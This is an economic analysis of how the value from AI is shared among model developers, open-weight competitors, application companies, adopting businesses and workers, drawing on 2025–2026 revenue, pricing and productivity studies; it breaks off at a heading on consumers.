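Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. Adding OpenAI's $50 billion gives $118 billion, or 0.36% of American GDP, which *Anthropic claims a potential $30T market* (Sahoo, 2026) puts at about $32.4 trillion. Sacra estimates that Anthropic had reached an annual rate of $80 billion by the end of October, which would raise the companies' combined share to 0.4%.

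Even that overstates the developers' share of the economy, because it counts their revenue rather than their value added. After paying for compute, Anthropic had $7.1 billion left in the third quarter, an annual rate of $28 billion, so its value added was less than 0.1% of GDP. Anthropic also has customers abroad.

OpenAI paid Microsoft about $17.2 billion in 2025, according to Republic World's *Leaked OpenAI Financials Reveal $34 Billion Spend and Massive Annual Losses*. That exceeded its revenue for the year, so by the simple definition its value added was negative. National accounts would show higher value added, because they count a firm's research and software as investment. Still, most of what customers pay the two developers goes to data-centre owners, chip makers and other suppliers.

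### What Anthropic's share price requires

In its prospectus, Anthropic cited the more than $40 trillion of value that knowledge workers produce each year, which an earlier version of the estimate put at $30 trillion. Fortune (2026) explains that Anthropic based the estimate on all the work AI models could do, rather than on what companies spend on software.

At $83 a share, investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. A simple calculation gives an idea of what it would have to earn:

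1. Investors who want 10% a year need the company to be worth $2.4 trillion after five years.
2. If its shares then cost 25 times its yearly profit, that profit has to be about $97 billion.
3. If it keeps 20% of its revenue as profit, it needs revenue of about $480 billion, seven times its third-quarter rate.

That revenue would be 1.2% of the $40 trillion. Rolfes (2026) calculated in *Anthropic* that even an earlier valuation of $965 billion would require revenue of $345–450 billion in 2030, so the simple calculation may be too generous.

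The $40 trillion measures the value of the work, not what anyone would pay for AI to do it, so a share of 1.2% is harder to reach than it sounds. Suppose AI took over a tenth of this work and developers charged a tenth of what it costs now. All developers together would then have revenue of $400 billion, which is less than Anthropic alone needs. If they could charge half of what the work costs now, they would have $2 trillion. The value of Anthropic's shares therefore depends at least as much on competition as on what AI can do.

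Demand may also grow more slowly in other fields than in programming, where Anthropic has done especially well. Lorica points out that when software gets cheaper, companies may build more of it. An insurer, by contrast, has the same number of claims however fast it processes them.

Investors have put about $250 billion into Anthropic, including the money from the listing, and value it at about $1.25 trillion more than that. If innovators keep the share of gains that Nordhaus estimated, their extra profits from a 3.5% rise in American productivity would be worth only about $250 billion. The same rise across the world economy would bring them roughly $1 trillion, divided among every developer and chip maker. Anthropic's shareholders are therefore betting that AI will raise output by much more than 3.5%, or that its developers will keep an unusually large share of the gain.

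### Who would receive the profit

Model developers have to pay their suppliers before they can keep any profit. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent 58 cents of every dollar it received on compute and infrastructure. About half of OpenAI's 2025 costs were payments to Microsoft. Google owns shares in Anthropic and also has a hosting contract with the company worth at least $121 billion, so Google could earn money from Anthropic even if the shares did badly.

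Staff receive high salaries, and many own shares. In February 2026 Anthropic arranged for current and former employees to sell $5–6 billion of theirs.

Shareholders own whatever profit is left. The public bought about 5% of Anthropic in the listing, and earlier investors, suppliers, founders and staff own most of the rest. Early investors have done far better than later ones.

| Date | Value of Anthropic | Rise from then to the listing price |
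|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $61.5 billion | 24-fold |
| September 2025 | $183 billion | 8-fold |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | 4-fold |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | 1.6-fold |
| November 2026 (listing) | $1.5 trillion | |

Investors' actual returns are somewhat lower because Anthropic kept issuing new shares. Their gains come from the higher prices later buyers paid, since the company has hardly made any profit yet. By 4 December, even investors who bought at the listing price were up 45%.

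Control of Anthropic is separate from the right to its profits. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters but no right to profits. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board. The founders also own ordinary shares, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If they keep the pledge, much of their gain will go to causes they choose. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the public interest as well as shareholders' returns.

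### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm to raise money, with a limit on investors' returns. For the first investors, the limit was 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit.

The cap would matter only if OpenAI became enormously profitable. Altman argued in May 2025 that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate advanced AI, but no longer did with many strong competitors. Investors also wanted ordinary shares, and SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, had made part of its funding depend on a restructuring.

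In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation with no cap on investors' returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and staff and other investors the rest. The foundation can receive more shares if OpenAI's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

Whether the foundation gained from the change depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. The table is based on the assumption that the caps would have allowed investors a total of $500 billion, and it leaves out the possible extra shares.

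| Total available to owners | Foundation's part with the caps | Foundation's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | $0 | $104 billion |
| $1 trillion | $500 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.5 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The foundation does better under the new arrangement if OpenAI is moderately successful, and much worse if OpenAI earns the vast profits the cap was meant for. OpenAI hopes to list its shares in the first half of 2027 and is seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). At that valuation, a 26% stake would be worth $325 billion, though share sales since 2025 have probably reduced the foundation's percentage.

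## Open-weight models and later entrants: how long a lead can be charged for

Anthropic and OpenAI spend billions of dollars developing each new model, while some competitors give away the weights of theirs. Many firms can sell access to the same open-weight model, so competition keeps its price fairly close to the cost of running it. The best open-weight models are several months behind the leading closed models, which customers can use only through the developer or its partners. The price a developer can charge for a closed model depends on how long that lag is and how much buyers will pay to avoid it.

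### Open-weight models since DeepSeek's R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem step by step before answering. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, it rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, cites a reported training cost of under $6 million, about a thousandth of what Anthropic's chief executive had projected for leading models by 2025–26, and concludes that expensive training no longer protects a developer from competition. But the $6 million covered only the final training run, not the research before it. Anthropic's quarterly revenue also more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026, after Grogan had declared the foundation model era over.

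Chinese companies have since released most of the strongest open-weight models, including Alibaba's Qwen, Zhipu's GLM and Moonshot AI's Kimi. Meta had long published the weights of its Llama models but didn't publish those of Muse Spark in April 2026.

The cheapest open-weight models still cost far less than the leading closed ones. In July 2026 DeepSeek V4 Flash was about 90% cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was already seven months old. But the median leading open-weight model was only about 15% cheaper than GPT-5.2. One likely reason the gap is so small is that the best open-weight models have become much larger. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, compared with 671 billion for the model underlying DeepSeek's R1, so it needs far more memory to run.

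### How far behind they are

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one scale. On this index, open-weight models were about three months behind the leading closed ones in October 2025. Epoch AI found that the lag averaged four months, or eight points, from January to May 2026. Four months may understate the lag a little. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the best closed models gain about 14 points a year, and at that pace eight points take about seven months.

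The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the government standards institute NIST, found a longer lag when it tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in May 2026, putting the model eight months behind the US frontier (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). DeepSeek's own report had shown V4 roughly level with the leading American models. CAISI committed to its tests in advance, and V4 did worse on several that DeepSeek had left out, including a set of unpublished software problems.

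*How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged closed ones by 8–10 months on private benchmarks, but only 4–6 months on public ones. Developers can't train their models on private questions they have never seen, so the difference suggests that public scores make open-weight models look better than they are. The gap between open and closed models had been smallest around the time of R1's release.

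Other estimates fall within the same range. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware) describes a study by Mozilla, and *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (Semafor, 2026) describes one by Britain's AI Security Institute. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers the same skills as the British study.

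| Who measured it | When | What they tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| AI Security Institute | August 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | General ability, Chinese models | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Understanding photos of furniture assembly | 7 months |
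| Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in results. The British institute and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on tasks such as turning a known software flaw into a working attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

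### How an open-weight model limits a closed model's price

A buyer who could use an open-weight model will pay more for a closed one only if it is better, and only up to what the improvement is worth:

highest price of the closed model = price of the open-weight model + value of the extra quality

If the closed model's only advantage is that it makes fewer errors, its extra value per task is the reduction in the error rate times the cost of an error. For example, if an open-weight model makes errors on 5% of tasks and a closed one on 3%, the closed model is worth an extra 2% of the cost of an error on each task.

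| | Sorting customers' emails | Changing a bank's payment software |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the open-weight model, per task | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Cost of an error | $1 | $500 |
| Value of avoiding errors on 2% of tasks | $0.02 | $10.00 |
| Highest price of the closed model | $0.12 | $10.10 |

The models are the same in both columns, but the bank would pay about 84 times as much as the company sorting emails. If the closed model costs 15 cents a task to run, its developer can't profitably sell it for sorting emails.

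A price gap as large as the 22-fold one between Claude Opus 4.6 and the most widely used Chinese model can last if the more expensive model saves its users enough time. A task that needs 10,000 output tokens costs 25 cents with Claude and about 1 cent with the Chinese model. For a programmer who costs $60 an hour, the 24-cent difference equals the cost of about 14 seconds of work. Claude is cheaper overall if its answer saves the programmer more correction time than that.

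Better models are worth much less where something else limits the work. Garicano and Saa-Requejo give the example of a tax authority looking for fraud. Existing models can already compare declarations and find anomalies, but officials must justify every decision in law and defend it on appeal, so a slightly cleverer model doesn't help much. Garicano and Saa-Requejo think most of the economy is like this and programming is unusual.

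Other closed models limit prices too. Suppose a second closed developer offers the bank a model that makes mistakes on 3.1% of tasks and charges $1 a task. The first developer's model is then better by 0.1 percentage points, which is worth 50 cents a task to the bank, so the developer can charge at most $1.50 instead of $10.10. For difficult work, a closed model that is nearly as good can limit the leader's price more than a free model several months behind.

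A developer would like to charge the bank $10 and the email company 12 cents, but it can't easily tell them apart. Instead, it can sell several models of different quality and let customers choose. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* models what happens when an open-weight competitor arrives. In the model, customers who gain little from AI switch to the competitor, and those who gain a lot stay with the best closed models. The closed developer cuts its prices for the customers in the middle, who might otherwise leave or split their work between open and closed models.

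The leading developers also sell cheap models that compete with open-weight ones. CAISI found that V4 cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, V4 ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

### What buyers choose

Demirer and colleagues studied how businesses choose between models, using data from Microsoft's cloud service and from OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can reach hundreds of models through one connection. By December 2025, 75 developers had offered open-weight models on OpenRouter and ten had offered closed ones. The number of firms running models for customers had grown from 27 to 90 in about a year, mostly because new firms were selling access to open-weight models.

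Open-weight models were about 90% cheaper than closed models with the same test scores. But their share of the text processed on OpenRouter rose only from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, and fell back to 25% by December. Their share of spending was much smaller, at about 3–8% if they cost a tenth as much per token on average.

Demirer and colleagues suggest two reasons why customers pay so much more for closed models. Test scores may miss real differences in quality, or customers may undervalue open-weight models because they don't know the brand, worry about privacy or want better support. CAISI's results favour the first explanation, since V4 did worse on tests that its developer hadn't chosen. A price gap based on quality would last longer than one based on unfamiliarity, which could shrink as customers learned to trust open-weight models.

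The amount OpenRouter's customers were willing to pay varied widely by type of work. They paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for work on search-engine rankings, but only 17 cents for translation. Programmers used the most capable models on average. Customers paid just 16 cents for legal work, although legal errors can be very expensive. OpenRouter's customers are mostly young technology companies, so large law firms may well pay more.

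Sellers also charged different prices for the same open-weight model, partly because some offered faster service. Sellers of identical models therefore keep some power over prices, but this power comes from how well they run the model rather than from owning it.

In their 2026 follow-up study, Demirer and colleagues again put the discount at about 90% and found that the leading models changed frequently. The ten most popular models of December 2025 handled about 60% of OpenRouter's traffic, and none had existed in February.

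### How fast the price of a given ability falls

Roodman estimated that the cost of reaching a given test score fell 13-fold a year, which works out at an average of 47% a quarter. Roodman and Bye report that the cost fell by 66% a quarter just after a score was first reached, but by 32% a quarter two years later. They suggest that the first developer to reach a new level can briefly charge extra for it, until competition and better technology bring the price down.

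At the initial rate of decline, a task that costs $1 when AI can first do it costs 34 cents three months later, so a lead is worth most in its first few months.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a slower decline in prices for leading models, of 5–10-fold a year. Both estimates use the prices customers pay, and a reader of Roodman and Bye's summary pointed out that investors have been subsidising those prices by covering developers' losses. Costs may therefore have fallen more slowly than prices.

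Closed developers have produced some of the steepest price falls themselves. In the most extreme example, the cost of answering science questions fell 725-fold, and both the expensive model and the cheap one came from OpenAI. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that this makes open-weight models less of a threat than they seem. Lower prices help closed developers keep their customers, but their profits are safe only if their running costs fall as fast as their prices.

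Developers rarely cut the price of a closed model after releasing it. Demirer and colleagues found that, weighted by use, only 0.9% of closed-model prices changed in a typical week, compared with 10.5% of open-weight prices. Developers usually release a better model at about the old price instead, along with a cheaper one that matches the old model's ability.

Revenue can grow under these conditions, but only if customers keep finding uses for the better models. Suppose a developer sells a million tasks a year at $1 each. If the price falls 13-fold in a year, the same million tasks bring in $77,000. To keep its revenue at $1 million, the developer has to sell about 923,000 tasks that were too difficult for last year's model, at $1 each.

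So far customers have found enough new tasks. In *Full Transcript*, an interview about where AI's value will go, the technology analyst Azeem Azhar estimates that customers outside China spent $110 billion on generative AI in the year to June 2026. The median ability of the models used on OpenRouter rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025, on an index from 0 to 1.

### The case that leads erode quickly

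Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that model developers lack the protection that earlier software companies had. People stay on Facebook because their friends are there, which economists call a network effect. A business that sends requests to a language model gains nothing from other businesses using the same model, and it keeps its data if it switches to another.

They think developers can't escape by staying ahead, because each new lead costs more than the last. They compare the developers to EMI, which spent the money from its CAT scanner on keeping its lead and needed a rescue by 1980. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, also thinks America's bet on the most advanced models may be losing ground to cheaper open-weight models.

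Revenue in 2026 supports only part of this argument. Anthropic's share of the two companies' combined revenue, counting only Anthropic and OpenAI, rose from 26% in 2025 to 63% in the third quarter of 2026, or about 60% after roughly adjusting for their different accounting. A lead in sales can therefore disappear within a year. But Anthropic, like OpenAI, develops expensive closed models. OpenAI's revenue kept growing until the autumn, so Anthropic gained mainly by winning new spending.

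When Garicano and Saa-Requejo wrote in May, Anthropic was forecasting an operating profit of about $559 million for the second quarter. The actual profit was higher, but Anthropic returned to a loss in the third quarter, as the two had warned it might. Competition hasn't yet stopped a leading developer from covering its costs, but the margin is thin.

An open-weight model limits prices only while someone is willing to pay to develop its successors. Moonshot has a commercial reason to publish its models, since other companies can then run them on their own computers. Alibaba charges customers to run its models on its cloud. Either company could stop publishing weights, as Meta did with Muse Spark. Garicano and Saa-Requejo therefore propose that Europe and other middle powers jointly pay for an open-weight model one or two steps behind the leaders, to keep the market competitive.

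### What could make a lead last

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training a leading model grows 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, if a follower had to repeat the leader's training run from eight months earlier, it would still spend about 43% of what the leader spends today.

Followers have come close to leading models with much less compute. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's index in January 2026, while OpenAI's GPT-5, released almost six months earlier, scored 150. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 used less than a tenth of GPT-5's training compute, though the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Followers can use published methods and train their models on the answers of stronger ones, a technique called distillation. Rising costs have kept the number of closed developers small, but open-weight models still follow a few months behind.

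**Learning from use.** Google's search engine improved as people used it. Garicano and Saa-Requejo doubt that AI models will do the same in many fields besides programming. Contracts with businesses usually bar developers from training on the businesses' data. Google also handled far more searches than Microsoft, whereas the gap in scale between closed and open-weight developers is smaller.

The evidence from programming is mixed. Anthropic's models were the most popular with programmers on OpenRouter until August 2025, when xAI's new Grok Code Fast 1 took a large share of the market. Learning from programmers could explain Anthropic's rapid growth in 2026, but so could better research or more compute.

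In Microsoft's data, slightly more than half of firms used a single model in a given month in mid-2025, down from over three-quarters two years earlier. Most firms that used several still did more than 90% of their work with one. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on OpenRouter, it took customers almost entirely from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and hardly any from other developers. OpenRouter makes switching very easy, so this is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's customers preferred to stay with Claude.

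*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains how such loyalty can arise without a contract. In the paper's model, a developer sets its fee and decides how much to publish about its AI model. A customer then adapts the AI model for its own product and learns to do this more cheaply. In the next period a competitor arrives, and the customer decides whether to switch.

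Suppose the customer's experience lowers the cost of adapting the developer's next model to $40,000, while adapting the competitor's would cost $80,000. The developer can then charge up to $40,000 more than the competitor. But if the developer has published tools that also work with the competitor's model, adapting the competitor's model might cost only $50,000, and the developer could then charge at most $10,000 more.

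Xu and colleagues find that the developer's best strategy depends on how much its customers learn:

- If they learn little, it publishes everything, charges a high fee and accepts that they will leave.
- If they learn more, it keeps the high fee but publishes less, so that switching stays expensive.
- If they learn a great deal, it charges a low fee at first to build up their experience, and can afford to publish more.

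A law that forces developers to publish everything can backfire, because a developer that expects to lose its customers has no reason to charge them a low fee at the start. The higher fee can discourage customers from adapting the model. This problem can disappear if customers can apply their experience to a competitor's model.

How much experience customers can reuse is an empirical question. Coding agents probably make it easier to adapt a product to a new model. But OpenAI's revenue levelled off after its disappointing autumn release instead of collapsing, which suggests many existing customers are slow to leave.

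A developer can keep its best model to itself or sell it only to selected customers. Competitors then can't train on its answers, and published estimates of how far they lag behind understate the real gap. The developer could also use the model to speed up its own research, which might extend its lead. But it gives up revenue while it waits, and restricting access gives other countries a reason to pay for alternatives. Market shares don't measure the advantage from a model kept in-house, because it has no sales.

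A follower with a good model may not have enough chips to serve everyone who wants it. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3. Epoch AI estimates that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee.

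Publishing a model's weights helps with this problem, because foreign firms with better chips can run the model. But those firms also need spare capacity, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. While chips are scarce, cheap models can't take over the whole market, however good they are. The shortage probably helped closed developers in 2026, and their position will weaken if supply catches up.

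### What a lead of a few months is worth

Nordhaus assumed that an innovator's advantage shrinks gradually. For AI models it may be more realistic to assume that a developer charges for its advantage until an open-weight model catches up, and then earns nothing extra from it. If the developer keeps a share α of a permanent saving for T years, and r is the discount rate, then:

developer's share of the total gain = α × (1 − e^(−rT))

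The table uses a discount rate of 9%.

| Length of the lead | Developer keeps the whole saving at first | Developer keeps half at first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 8 months | 5.8% | 2.9% |
| 2 years | 16.5% | 8.2% |

With the lags measured in 2025 and 2026, the developer would keep roughly 1.5–6% of the gain from each improvement, not far from Nordhaus's 2%, and would have to recover the cost of training from that share. The share would be higher if customers stayed after competitors caught up, and lower with competition from other closed models.

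A small percentage can still be a lot of money if the improvements are large and frequent. A developer that always stays four months ahead can charge for a new lead with every release, even though each lead is short. But in the earlier example, where each model cost three times as much to train as the last, the developer made a large profit only once training costs stopped rising. If its models also stopped improving, open-weight models would catch up in about four to eight months, and the developer would have less than a year of high profits unless its customers were slow to leave.

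## Businesses and consumers that use AI

If model developers can charge more for a better model for only a few months, most of the gain from AI should go to others. It could go to companies that build applications on top of models, other businesses that buy AI, those businesses' workers, or consumers. So far, the evidence of a large gain is clearest for consumers, though the estimates depend heavily on the answers of a minority of users.

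### Coding tools and their suppliers

Cursor, which makes a program that developers use to write software with AI, is one of the most successful application companies. Its annualised revenue was $1 billion in November 2025, and Sacra estimates that it reached $4 billion in May 2026. But Cursor spent more on serving customers than they paid in the quarter to January, when its gross margin was −23%, according to The Information's *The Nuances of Cursor's Gross Margin*. Software companies usually have gross margins of 70–80%, according to Newcomer.

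Newcomer traced the losses mainly to individual programmers who paid for a subscription and used far more AI than it covered, which left Cursor with large bills from Anthropic. Suppose ten people each pay $20 a month. Nine of them use $10 worth of AI and the tenth uses $156 worth. Cursor collects $200 and owes $246, a gross margin of −23%. Older kinds of software don't have this problem because an extra hour of use costs the seller almost nothing. Large companies are more profitable customers because they pay partly according to use, and they now provide about 60% of Cursor's revenue.

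By April 2026 Cursor's gross margin was slightly positive. Sacra attributes this to Cursor sending more requests to cheaper models and using its own Composer models. Cursor developed Composer from Moonshot's open-weight models, according to Amplifying, so open-weight models gave it a way to depend less on the leading developers.

Cursor also competed with the developers whose models it used. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had passed $2.5 billion in annualised revenue by February 2026, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. Cursor's was $2 billion in the same month, The Decoder reports. A developer has a cost advantage over its own customers. Suppose Anthropic spends $5 to run a task and charges other companies $10 for it. Cursor loses money if it sells the task for less than $10, but Anthropic can sell it through Claude Code for $8 and make $3. Anthropic would make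 $5 if Cursor sold the task using Claude, but Cursor might use another developer's model, which would earn Anthropic nothing.

A supplier can also refuse to sell. SpaceX, which owns the model developer xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would withhold future models from Cursor, and proposed to stop supplying it altogether on 12 November. It argued that Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. OpenAI had expected more than $1 billion a year from Cursor, according to AInauten's *OpenAI Cut Off a Billion-Dollar Customer to Avoid Elon Musk*. Anthropic had blocked another coding company, Windsurf, in June 2025, when OpenAI was planning to buy it.

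Cursor's owners still did extremely well. SpaceX paid $60 billion in shares for the company, Fortune (2026) reports, or 15 times Cursor's annualised revenue in May. SpaceX gained more than 3,000 customers that each spend at least $100,000 a year, and engineers that xAI badly needed. Cursor had earned very little from its customers after paying for models, so its founders and investors made their money by selling to a developer that wanted to catch up.

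Application companies in other fields may face less competition from developers, but outsiders can't easily check their margins. The Information reports that some start-ups record part of their spending on AI models as marketing. This raises their gross margin without reducing their losses.

### What adopting businesses have gained

Most of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues had yet to see AI affect productivity, and on average they expected a gain of only 1.4% over the next three years. The consultancy Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and concluded that "the value didn't arrive", according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

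In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) got more positive answers from nearly 750 American executives, especially those in finance and high-skill services. But their later summary, *AI, Productivity, and Work*, reports that measured gains were smaller than executives perceived. The gains came more from new products and higher demand than from lower costs.

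*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) used company accounts rather than executives' impressions, and found no significant link between AI adoption and revenue per employee at large American companies from 2016 to 2025. However, only 1% of the companies used AI deeply in 2022 and 5.7% (fewer than 30) in 2025, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

Babina, He and Jiang (2026), in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, found that productivity grew about one percentage point a year faster between 2018 and 2024 at firms that increased their investment in AI, as reported by Long (2026) in *Fact of the Week*. Over six years that adds up to about 6%. AI may not have caused all of the difference, because well-run firms may both invest more in AI and grow faster for other reasons.

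Adopting AI can lower profits at first. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses census data on American manufacturers for 2017 and 2021, before generative AI was common. Factories that adopted AI became less productive and less profitable at first, and unfinished goods piled up while they adjusted. Early adopters later grew faster, as the J-curve predicts, but McElheran and colleagues found this only among firms that got through the initial dip, and a firm deciding whether to adopt can't be sure that it will.

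*AI as Shared Business Infrastructure* (Barwick, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gains, among very small firms. The study followed sellers on a Chinese shopping platform that added AI to its software in 2024. The AI wrote product descriptions, edited pictures, suggested products to stock and helped with customer service. The study matched sellers that used the AI with similar sellers that didn't, and compared how their sales changed. Among sellers with annual sales below 5 million yuan (about $700,000), using the AI raised monthly sales by 51.6%, mostly through more orders. The smallest sellers gained the most in percentage terms.

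After a free month, the AI cost 99 yuan a month, or about $14. With the AI, a shop selling 50,000 yuan of goods a month would sell almost 26,000 yuan more. If it made a 5% profit on the extra sales, it would earn about 1,300 yuan, or 13 times the fee. The platform therefore charged far less than the AI was worth to a typical user, though the platform may also have benefited from the extra trade.

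An effect of 51.6% is surprisingly large. Sellers who were already planning to expand may have been keener to try the AI, and matching can't fully rule this out. Barwick and colleagues confirmed the result with a second statistical method designed to deal with this problem. The study measured sales, so the profit in the example is only an illustration.

The Federal Reserve (2026) reported that national output and employment figures still showed only limited signs of a broad change in July. The Chinese result shows that AI can help some firms a great deal, but a small shop with poor product descriptions has more to gain from a writing tool than a large company with a marketing department.

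### Why an adopter's gain may not last

A business that cuts its costs with AI earns more until its competitors do the same. A standard model, named after the 19th-century economist Augustin Cournot, shows how the gain moves to customers. Several firms sell the same product, each decides how much to sell, and the price depends on the total. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the price is:

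price = (a + sum of all firms' costs per unit) / (n + 1)

In the formula, n is the number of firms and a is the lowest price at which nobody would buy. If one of four firms saves $100 a unit, the price falls by $100 / 5, or $20. The table assumes that AI saves each adopter $100 a unit after paying for the AI, and that every firm stays in business.

| Firms using AI | Fall in price | Change in an adopter's profit per unit | Change in a non-adopter's profit per unit |
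|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | $20 | +$80 | −$20 |
| 2 of 4 | $40 | +$60 | −$40 |
| 3 of 4 | $60 | +$40 | −$60 |
| 4 of 4 | $80 | +$20 | |

The first firm to adopt gains $80 a unit, but once all four have adopted, each keeps only $20 of the saving and customers receive the other $80. The last firm still has to adopt, because otherwise it loses $60 a unit. AI can therefore become essential to businesses without making them much more profitable. With n firms, customers receive n / (n + 1) of a saving that every firm makes, which is half with one firm and 90% with nine.

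There is little direct evidence on whether businesses are passing on their savings from AI. AI has helped programmers a great deal, but Carollo and colleagues found that software prices have risen. They suggest that part of the increase may reflect new AI features, in which case customers are paying more for a better product. Barwick and colleagues found that buyers on the Chinese platform gained more choice, and that adopters didn't simply take sales from their competitors. More sellers entered and offered more new products in the categories where buyers and sellers had found it hardest to get good information.

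A business keeps more of the gain if it owns a complementary asset that its competitors can't easily get, as Walmart and IKEA did when shipping became cheap. AI itself is rarely such an asset. In another version of their paper, Baslandze, McClure and colleagues conclude that firms mostly rent AI instead of investing in their own equipment, and their competitors can rent it too. But Babina and colleagues attribute the productivity gains in their study to organisation capital, meaning a firm's own procedures and knowledge of how to work. Competitors can rent the same model without knowing how the firm reorganised its work around it.

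### Whether reorganisation is the hard part

Garicano and Saa-Requejo think the firms that use AI well will keep much of the value it creates, because using it well is difficult. Most organisations already have access to good enough models, but they lack a better way of organising the work, managers with the authority to impose it, useful private data, and the political skill to overcome resistance.

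Garicano and Saa-Requejo give the example of American hospitals, which adopted digital records but hadn't learned to use them well. Under the HITECH Act, the government spent $27 billion from 2009 onwards to help digitize records. More than a decade later, doctors were spending about half their day filling in records and about a quarter with patients.

Even in programming, where AI works unusually well, other parts of the job have limited the gain. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 300 million records of work, such as code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms. The firms adopted AI at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare those that had just started with those that hadn't yet. AI made programmers faster at writing code, but the firms' output of software rose by less, because colleagues still had to check the code. If a team can check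 only ten changes a day, it still finishes only ten when AI raises the number it writes from ten to 15. Checking also took longer with AI agents, and a larger share of the changes needed revision.

A counterargument is that more capable agents will reduce the need to reorganise. An agent that can check code reliably would remove the delay that Chen and Stratton found, and one that can write up a patient's visit would save doctors some time each day. Imas expects such bottlenecks to slow the gains, but thinks better tools, training and reorganisation will reveal the gains "sooner than later". On the Chinese platform, the provider built AI into software that sellers already used, so a shop with five employees didn't need a plan to reorganise.

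This reply is convincing for technical work such as connecting systems, moving data and checking routine output. It is weaker where the obstacle is permission, because a better agent can prepare a tax decision but still lack the legal authority to make it. Good judgment may also remain important. Barwick and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI business assistant helped entrepreneurs who were already doing well and hurt those who were doing badly, because the two groups acted on different parts of similar advice.

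Few firms have tested the reply on a large scale. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite the 2026 Stanford AI Index, which found that agents still accounted for less than 10% of activity in nearly all business functions.

If agents do make reorganisation easy, businesses may benefit less than they hope. If a firm can install an agent in an afternoon, so can its competitors, and they will soon be in the bottom row of the table. The difficulty that Garicano and Saa-Requejo describe delays the gains but protects the profits of the firms that overcome it.

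### Whether the gains reach wages

So far, productivity gains from AI have raised pay very little. The best direct evidence comes from Denmark, where the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations to official pay records. In their 2025 study, chatbot users saved about 3% of their working time on average, but AI had no significant effect on earnings or hours, and the results ruled out average effects larger than 1%. They estimated that workers received only 3–7% of the value of their productivity gains as higher earnings.

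Their data end in 2024, before coding agents became common, and pay may take years to adjust. Danish unions also negotiate many wages collectively, so an individual who becomes more productive may not get a rise quickly. But other evidence is similar. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) found smaller effects on productivity and employment in labour-force surveys and official records than in experiments. Carollo and colleagues describe the effects on the American labour market as small and mixed, with some signs of an effect on people early in their careers.

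Executives and employees disagree about how AI will affect employment. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years, while American employees expected it to increase employment by 0.5%.

### How much consumers gain

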